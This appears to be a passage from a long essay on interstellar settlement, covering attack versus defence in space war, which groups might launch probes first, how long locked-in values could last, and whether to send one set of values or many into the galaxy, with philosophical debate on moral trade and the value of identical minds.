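Millidge argues that defenders would have the advantage in a war between two galaxies of roughly equal strength, because an invasion fleet would probably fail (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, 2026). The ships would have to carry fuel to brake on arrival, and burn more fuel to accelerate that extra mass. A braking ship also points its exhaust at its target, and a large fleet might have to brake for thousands of years in full view of the defenders. Magnetic sails, which slow a ship by drag, would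 save fuel but give off radiation that defenders could see.

An attacker that only wants to destroy things doesn't need to slow down. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, considers a projectile of a million tonnes that travels at 90% of light speed. Defenders could heat its surface with a laser, so that the escaping vapour pushed it off course. To make it miss by 100 kilometres with 4,000 seconds left, they would have to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second. The review estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules and disputes Millidge's claim that deflection is easy. But the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defenders would still use only around a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

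Warning time is a greater difficulty, because a fast projectile follows close behind the light that reveals its launch. From a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a projectile at 90% of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the defenders saw it leave. From a star 10 light years away, they would have 13 months' warning, or about five weeks if the projectile travelled at 99% of light speed.

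Distance affects lasers in a similar way. A beam spreads into a spot with a radius of at least

r = 1.22λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the mirror that focuses the beam. With a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, visible light would spread over a radius of about 14 million kilometres on its way to a galaxy 2.5 million light years away. At 10 light years, the radius would be only about 58 kilometres. The review says Millidge's lasers would need far larger mirrors than he assumed. It exaggerates how much larger by its own formula, but the formula is standard. As Finnveden argued, a moving habitat could still dodge.

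Millidge's case is therefore much stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars, and MacAskill's mechanism needs individual star systems to be safe.

The review also objects that Millidge's result is circular, because he assumes that the two sides are equal. Stone, who would ban interstellar travel until humanity could govern it safely, guesses that a defender needs only a fifth of an attacker's energy, or perhaps as little as a twentieth. Even with a fivefold advantage, a single system could lose to an owner that used the full energy of six similar ones, and that owner would then have seven. The first allocation can last only if the defender's advantage is larger than any advantage in forces that an attacker can assemble. The rich country that won 700 systems in the auction above would struggle to coordinate them all across light years, but it might need only a few to conquer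 another.

New settlements may also be much weaker than established ones. Stone expects the first arrivals to have a lead of no more than a few years, and guesses that they would need about 20 years to build even a basic swarm of solar collectors. He thinks attackers would have the advantage until then. A second group could therefore take a system from the first, and control might go to whichever group finishes building defences first.

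Experts disagree about the balance between attack and defence even in orbit around the Earth, where the weapons are much better understood. Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that the common belief that orbit favours attackers is wrong and pushes states into a self-defeating arms race. Settlements that held the same mistaken belief could start a similar arms race.

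### Would the most dogmatic group launch first?

If early claims last, the values of the first people to launch matter a great deal. Olson expects them to be a small, secretive and dogmatic group. A probe that takes millions of years to report back will not make anyone on Earth rich, so Olson thinks its backers must be looking for meaning, which they could find in a story that gives them a role in the billions of years ahead. They would need to be nearly certain of their aims before the launch, since they couldn't change their minds afterwards. This would give them a reason to expel anyone with doubts.

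A group with a specific aim for space would have reasons to stay small. More people will oppose any such aim than share it, and opponents can easily infiltrate or sabotage a large public project. Olson imagines a secret network inside a few powerful companies, led by someone with a grand plan for the universe.

Even people who want to leave the universe alone might have to launch probes. Olson supposes that their view prevails for 1,000 years and then falls out of favour just long enough for someone to release one probe. Distant galaxies would then end up the same as if nobody had ever held that view. Its supporters could protect those galaxies more reliably by sending probes of their own to occupy them and keep everyone else out.

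Olson himself notes, however, that slightly faster probes could overtake the first ones. A small group that relied on widely available technology would probably have the slower probes. Olson fears that it might therefore try to prevent all later launches, even if that meant sacrificing everyone on Earth. But the group would have to do this without being stopped, and its own launch would use so much energy that others might notice.

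The claim about certainty is also open to doubt. The craft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A group unsure of its aims could use such craft to claim territory and decide later what to do with it. People with different aims could support that plan, so it would face less opposition than a plan to impose one group's beliefs. Olson gives good reasons why dogmatic groups would want to launch, but he doesn't show that more open-minded groups would not.

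### Earlier contests on Earth and around the Sun

Stone doubts that much will remain undecided by the time anyone can settle other stars. He divides the competition into three stages:

| Stage | How one actor could win | Share of the long-term future that Stone thinks it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Control of the most powerful AI or of self-replicating machines | about 70% |
| The Solar System | Control of a Dyson swarm | about 30% |
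| The galaxy | Reaching other stars first | almost none |

The percentages are his own guesses. He mainly argues that whoever controls the Sun's energy can decide who leaves the Solar System. Suppose one actor uses a laser to push a craft towards Alpha Centauri while another builds a Dyson swarm. The swarm's builder could soon block the beam, leaving the craft too slow or unable to brake, and then use the swarm to send its own probes to thousands of stars.

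In Stone's model of how a swarm grows, a rival that started four years late would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, and one that started five years late about 150 times. Readers questioned whether such a lead would ever arise. One thought every group with the necessary technology would start as soon as it could, because even a year's delay would be ruinous. Another suspected that economic growth on Earth could settle the contest before the Solar System mattered.

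If Stone is right about the early stages, the stars would mostly go to whoever had already won. He also thinks lock-in would be almost impossible if several actors competed for the galaxy. But under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, the dispersal of those actors could itself be a lock-in, and each actor could also fix its own values later. The interstellar stage therefore matters most if nobody wins the first two stages.

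### How long a lock-in could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that a dominant institution could store its values and fight off rivals on Earth. They are less certain that it could give AI systems the intended values and prevent all later drift. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't show that they have ruled out every cause of drift.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. To last for billions of years, it would have to leave Earth, which requires more technology than humans have now, and it might encounter physical events that nobody has predicted. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability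 of at least 20%. Neither figure is the probability that anyone will build such a society.

They name alien civilisations as the most likely cause of disruption, since aliens might already be more powerful when the two sides meet. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. Hanson expects a meeting with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so he concludes that nobody is really talking about "forever".

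Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count any value lock-in that lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is, so one with that effect would count even if it ended after a billion years. Meeting aliens might not end a lock-in. Olson expects two expanding civilisations to block each other where they meet. If defenders have the advantage in conflicts between galaxies, each civilisation could keep its own values on its side of the border, unless messages from the other persuaded it to change them.

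### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson challenges the wider thesis. He argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software becomes less reliable and harder to maintain over time, even though it doesn't age as bodies do. And many immortal beings could keep competing without any of them taking over.

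The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because a firm keeps replacing its staff and can't consult a copy of its founder, while an AI institution could restart the original AI. But Hanson still doubts that values separate easily from the rest of a mind, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are uncertain about this.

Hanson adds that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, a power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, competition continues until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson thinks a takeover would require a single AI system to quickly get far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

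MacAskill's later argument about star systems doesn't depend on such a takeover, because many owners could each keep what they had. A reader of his summary of the argument, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether natural selection would still operate among lasting institutions with conflicting values. If defence were strong enough, no institution could eliminate another, and once every star was occupied, none could grow by settling new ones. Selection could then continue only through trade, persuasion and changes inside each territory, so it might be slow.

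Hanson's last objection is to the remedy MacAskill favours in his book, a long period of reflection before humanity spreads to the stars, with limits on competition in the meantime. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to enforce those limits could itself lock in everyone's values, probably much faster than competition would.

### Proposals to keep the outcome open

MacAskill still wants to delay widespread settlement. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that people know too little about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make unnoticed mistakes permanent.

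A delay wouldn't have to begin now. MacAskill suggests agreements that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's. New space laws could also make any claim beyond the Solar System depend on international agreement. He thinks this might meet little resistance today, because the people who write space law consider rapid expansion extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

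MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If AI makes society change much faster, 20 years might be too long, so he suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

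Renewal partly answers Hanson, because a body that enforced a delay would lose its powers unless others agreed to extend them. The body must not be able to extend them alone, or it could use each term to secure the next. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as votes or moral reflection.

However, temporary rules work best before anyone launches, because a rule's expiry doesn't bring back a probe. If a country received a 20-year lease on a star 100 light years away, the lease would end before its probe arrived, and a well-defended settlement could ignore an order to leave. Even before launch, if a ban on launches expires automatically, a group that wants to leave only has to block its renewal once.

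## Whether one set of values or many is the better bet

Even if founders could delay the first launch by a century, they would still have to choose between sending one set of values everywhere and letting many sets develop independently. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a small change in values would do and how likely the founders are to start with the wrong values.

### The case for fidelity

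In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He supports this by imagining minds that lack just one human value. A mind without a dislike of repetition might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. One that cared about feelings but not their causes would feel that it had found love or made a discovery without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

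These examples work only if the values of the parts of a good future multiply. Suppose ten things make a future good, and a settlement keeps nine of them and loses the tenth. It keeps 90% of the total if their values add, but nothing if they multiply. If it instead kept 80% of each, it would have 80% of the total by addition but only 11% by multiplication. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* uses this kind of multiplication in its argument that a very good future is fragile. Real values are probably a mixture. A world without music would be poorer, while a world without consciousness might be worthless. Yudkowsky claims only that several losses would each be fatal, not that every loss would be.

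How much harm a difference in values does also depends on how much power people have to act on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that people with different ideas of a good life still agree that health and wealth are worth having, because these help with almost any aim. With much better technology, that agreement could break down. Someone who valued only pleasure might turn lives into unbroken bliss with hardly any desires left. Someone who thought a good life meant getting what one wants might see little value in the result.

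Human settlers would probably keep their dislike of repetition because they would inherit human brains, but engineered agents might not have it. Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without boredom to make it try new things. In his view, it needs to explore only until further searching stops turning up better options, and it could then repeat the best one it had found and still thrive.

The other worry is that values will change without limit. In the random-walk model, a lineage is typically 10 step-lengths from its founders' values after 100 steps, and about 32 after 1,000. Hanson notes in "On Value Drift" that how bad this is depends on how quickly a person's regard for other values falls with their distance from the person's own. If a founder's regard halved with every step-length, it would fall to about a thousandth after 100 steps and about one three-billionth after 1,000. If it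 fell in proportion to 1/(1 + distance), it would still be 9% after 100 steps and 3% after 1,000. Two founders who expect the same amount of drift could therefore disagree completely about whether to prevent it.

Yudkowsky wants to protect an inheritance that includes the standards people use to revise their morals, rather than defend their present opinions. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he argues that random changes don't tend to be improvements. Someone has to apply a standard, and he thinks the relevant standard exists only in human brains.

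### The case for diversity

The founders' values could contain serious errors. People who had fixed their values in 1700 might have spread slavery to other star systems. Forethought observes that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 the industry was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. If those animals matter, present values contain an enormous mistake. Many past reforms happened because the people who were wronged protested. Chickens can't protest, and designers could make digital workers who never complained.

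Past progress is weak evidence that people will correct such mistakes. As Forethought argues, people today judge history by modern values, so they would see a trend towards those values as progress whichever way history had gone. Present agreement is also weak evidence that everyone would agree after long reflection. Two people who walk in different directions from the same place are still close together after 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

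If nobody knows which values are right, separate societies could try different ones. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single community to suit everyone. He proposed a framework in which people could found any kind of community they liked and freely join or leave it. Communities that nobody wanted to live in would empty. People would not have to know in advance what the best society looked like, as long as they could recognise a bad one after trying it.

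This works less well across interstellar distances. Leaving a town is easy, but leaving a settlement 10 light years from its neighbour takes a starship, and the children born there didn't choose to live there. News of each experiment also has to reach other settlements. Those within one galaxy could learn from each other over the centuries, but Olson calculated that signals from most of the galaxies the fastest probes reach could never get back to the home galaxy.

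The framework isn't neutral between values either, because every community has to let people leave. If a settlement's values drifted so far that it dropped that rule, its experiment would continue even if nobody wanted it to. Founders who want lasting diversity therefore need a few rules to be passed on faithfully, much like the common constitution Ord suggested.

### Moral trade

Groups with different values can also gain by trading with each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider more important.

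People with opposing values can still benefit from trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. Ord shows that both can have reason to accept the deal even with some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the original plan as worth $500 to their own cause. Each should still accept the trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that cause.

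The gains could be much larger in space. Forethought imagines one group that wants an ordinary human utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets almost everything it wants. Groups can sometimes also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

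A small group could also buy protection for those whom nobody else cares about. Suppose a group with 10% of all resources wants every digital worker to be treated well, and good treatment would cost the other owners 1% of their output. Compensating those owners would take 0.9% of all resources, or 9% of what the group owns, leaving the group 91% for its own projects.

Trade helps much less when each group wants as many resources as it can get and has its own exact idea of how to use them. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Each might gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

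Victoria and Paul can also check on each other once a year. Groups in different galaxies can't, though Forethought thinks superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody could break. Dividing territory before launch needs less trust, because each group then gets what it wants without the other's later help. But a common authority that enforced the division could also prevent trades. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban the things a minority values most. It compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who valued only pleasure might see as banning the best goods money can buy.

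### The bet in numbers

Suppose each set of values has a 10% chance of being right, and that galaxies turn out well if the values governing them are right and worthless otherwise. The 10% is illustrative, but it is close to MacAskill's estimate, reported by Forethought, that the expected value of the future if humanity survives is 5–10% of what it could be.

If the founders send one set everywhere, there is a 10% chance that every galaxy turns out well and a 90% chance that none does. If 100 independent sets each get an equal share, about ten shares turn out well. The expected result is 10% in both cases. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically falls from that average, is

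σ = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the chance that a set is right and N is the number of sets. It is 30 percentage points for one set and 3 for 100.

| | One set everywhere | 100 independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share that turns out well | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation | 30 points | 3 points |
| Chance that at least one share turns out well | 10% | 99.997% |
| Chance that more than half turns out well | 10% | almost 0 |
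| Expected value, if value is the square root of the good share | 10% | 31% |

Someone who counts every good galaxy equally and cares only about the average outcome has no reason to prefer one set of values or many. Someone who thinks the first good galaxies matter most should prefer many sets. For example, if a future's value is the square root of the fraction that is good, a future that is 10% good has 32% of the maximum value. But someone who will be satisfied only if most of the universe turns out well should send one set, because 100 independent sets have practically no chance of producing that outcome.

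The sets would probably not be independent, since settlers from one culture take many of the same mistakes with them. If the correlation between any two sets is 0.2, the standard deviation for 100 sets rises from 3 points to about 14, and adding more sets would never bring it below 13. Groups with different starting points would reduce the risk more than additional settlements with the same starting point.

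Defenders of fidelity can also reject the assumption that every set of values is equally likely to be right. If values are fragile, a set that has drifted at random may be far less likely to be right than one that people have thought about carefully. Suppose the founders' set has a 10% chance of being right and each drifted set has a 0.1% chance. With 100 drifted sets, the expected good share is only 0.1%. Even someone who wanted just one good share would have a 9.5% chance of getting it, slightly worse than with the founders' set alone. Much of the disagreement about diversity depends on these two probabilities.

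### How learning and threats change the odds

Learning from other societies can raise the average, but only if people tend to adopt better values when they see them. If ten sets of values are right and 90 are wrong, and the right ones gain 5% on the wrong ones in each round of persuasion, about 94% of the shares would have the right values after 100 rounds. If the wrong values were more persuasive by the same margin, fewer than 0.1% would. If societies copied one another at random, only one set would eventually remain, and the founders would be back to a 10% chance of everything turning out well.

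Sending many sets of values makes it more likely that at least one region turns out very bad. Suppose each set has a 1% chance of creating terrible suffering. With one set, there is a 1% chance that the whole universe is terrible. With 100, there is about a 63% chance that at least one share of it is, if the risks are independent. The expected number of terrible galaxies is the same either way, so someone who simply added up the suffering would be indifferent, but someone who thought that one region of torture was enough to ruin the future would want to send one set.

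The average itself gets worse if different groups threaten each other. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. If he gives in, she will use his resources for things he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

If groups used 1% of all galaxies to carry out such threats, and a galaxy of suffering were 20 times as bad as a good galaxy is good, the threats would do twice as much harm as the good done by the 10% of all galaxies that are good. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

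A civilisation whose members all shared one set of values would have much less to fear from threats of this kind. Rules against threats might protect a diverse civilisation, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept such rules or that the rules would last. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied the subject closely, and little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The case for diversity therefore has a large gap, because the differences that make trade possible also give each group something to threaten.

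### Are a thousand identical minds worth a thousand times one?

Variety may also be good in itself, apart from its effects. If so, a universe of identical happy minds would lack something even if its founders had made no mistakes. This matters in practice because, with single-agent replication, founders could choose the happiest mind they knew how to build and copy it everywhere.

Part of the problem is how to count experiences when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between Duplication, the view that there are two experiences, and Unification, the view that there is one experience with two physical bases. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends Duplication by considering someone who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it.

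The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought likely. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere, whatever anyone did, so on Unification nobody could cause a new pain or prevent one. Unification would also make it harder to learn from evidence. In such a universe, a few observers wrongly measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 3.1 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. People can trust 2.7 because far more observers get it, but that reason disappears if identical experiences count only once.

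The philosopher Arnold Zuboff takes the opposite view. In *One Self* (1990), he imagines you and an exact duplicate lying side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, but at the end it is as if you had. He concludes that one person had both bodies all along. Bostrom answers a version of this argument by pointing out that two separate but identical streams of experience would fit the story equally well.

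If Bostrom is right, a thousand identical minds have a thousand experiences. He doesn't discuss whether they are worth a thousand times as much as one, and we can't tell from the number of experiences alone.

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai uses a thought experiment to ask how much extra copies are worth. You live in one of 100 identical copies of a simulation, and the operators are almost out of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing everything. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai prefers the certain option because extra copies seem to add little. One commenter asked whether the preference would remain if another 50 copies were safe elsewhere, and thought that indifference would then look more reasonable. That can be consistent with Dai's view,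 because if extra copies add almost nothing, neither option matters much once 50 are safe.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, develops a theory on which variety matters. It compares a world of very different excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone lives an exact copy of the best of those lives. Most theories imply that the world of copies is better. On these theories, raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement, and the result would be exactly as good as the world of copies, because both would have the same number of people at each level of welfare. MacAskill finds that ranking hard to accept.

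On his view, similar lives count for less as their number grows, and their combined value approaches a limit. To illustrate, suppose the value of n identical lives is

V = L(1 − e^(−n/L))

where L is the limit and one very good life is worth about 1. With L set at a million, the theories give these totals:

| | Count every experience (Duplication) | Count identical experiences once (Unification) | Saturation, with a limit of a million |
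|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 identical lives | 1,000 | 1 | 999.5 |
| A billion identical lives | 1 billion | 1 | about 1 million |
| A billion almost identical lives | 1 billion | 1 billion | about 1 million |
| A billion very different lives | 1 billion | 1 billion | up to 1 billion |

The formula and the limit are only examples, but they show why population size matters. Saturation gives almost the same answer as simple counting for a thousand minds, but a very different one for a galaxy full of copies. The table also shows why Unification is a poor way to defend variety. As MacAskill points out in a follow-up to the draft, a civilisation could satisfy it by changing the shade of a background object in each life.

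He defends the value of variety by asking what people would choose within a single life. Most would probably not want to relive their best moment forever, even if they could never become bored. If that preference is reasonable within one life, a similar preference may be reasonable across many lives. The comparison would not persuade someone who thinks a life has a unity that a group of separate people lacks.

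The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing the copies with varied lives makes some individuals worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this but argues that the same objection would rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from their benefits to someone. A reader raised a different objection: in an infinite and varied universe, every kind of experience may already exist without limit, so a new happy life here might add nothing. Bostrom used a similar objection against Unification.

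Variety may also be less attractive to people who care most about suffering. *The Reified Referent*, a critical response, warns that valuing variety could encourage a civilisation to widen the range of both good and bad experiences. MacAskill suggests that the theory could treat all bad experiences as one type, in which case varied suffering would be no worse than uniform suffering. Even then, a search for new kinds of happiness could accidentally produce new kinds of misery.

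Even if variety of lives is good in itself, founders may not need many sets of values to get it. One civilisation that valued variety could deliberately create many kinds of life. Conversely, MacAskill notes that many groups could each look for the best life and all settle on the same one. They would then have to coordinate to keep their lives different.

### Whose judgement should count?

If a settlement gave up friendship over 1,000 years, its people might live alone without feeling lonely and think their ancestors were needy. The founders would have been appalled. Whether the change was a loss would depend partly on whose judgement counts.

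The founders can say that they took the risks and wanted a particular kind of future. But they can judge only by what they knew, and they would count the removal of any moral blind spots as a loss too. Many founders would also want their descendants to correct them, so they can't treat every departure from their present opinions as a failure.

The descendants know what their lives are like, and they have to live them. But their approval can't show that a change in their values was good, since whatever changed their values would also have changed what they approve of. Machines that wanted only to make paperclips would approve of a universe full of paperclips if they replaced the settlers. The same problem arises when people today judge their own values to be better than their ancestors'.

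A standard that belongs to neither side would avoid both problems, if one exists. Forethought considers the possibility that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Founders and descendants could then both be wrong, and either might find the truth too strange to want to act on. If no such truths exist, each side could ask what it would want after ideal reflection. But people can disagree about what counts as ideal reflection, including how much weight to give first intuitions and how far to follow arguments. Even after each side's best reflection, founders and descendants could reach different conclusions, with no standard for choosing between them.

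*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a related disagreement. On a "humanity forever" view, great futures have values that people today would recognise, and a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if it contained nothing offensive. On the "worthy successor" view, great futures must differ radically from the present, including in their values. Neither side can settle the disagreement by citing the successors' satisfaction.

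A more modest approach is to judge a change by how it came about. Founders might accept changes that came from evidence, argument and experience, and object to those that came from copying errors, luck or competition for territory. The settlers who gave up friendship might have tried both ways of life and compared them, or solitary people might have founded more colonies. This test doesn't determine whether life without friendship is worse, but it gives the founders more reason to trust the change in the first case.

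Hanson doubts that anyone can control changes in values for now. Earlier generations had to accept that later ones would not share their values. He thinks a world government strong enough to stop these changes would be too difficult and dangerous to attempt now, and he recommends accepting what people can't change.

This is a good reason not to spend effort on a hopeless project, but it doesn't make the loss good. For most of history, parents had to accept that many of their children would die young, and we don't now think those deaths were harmless because they were unavoidable. If exact copying and stored originals made it possible to preserve values, Hanson's argument from history would be much weaker, and founders would have to decide whether to use these methods.

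Founders might still hesitate to fix their values for all time, because people today are descendants of others who might have wanted to do the same. A medieval bishop with that power might have thought it his duty to use it to save later generations from heresy. Most people now are glad he didn't have it, so founders need a better reason than their own certainty, which he would have felt too.
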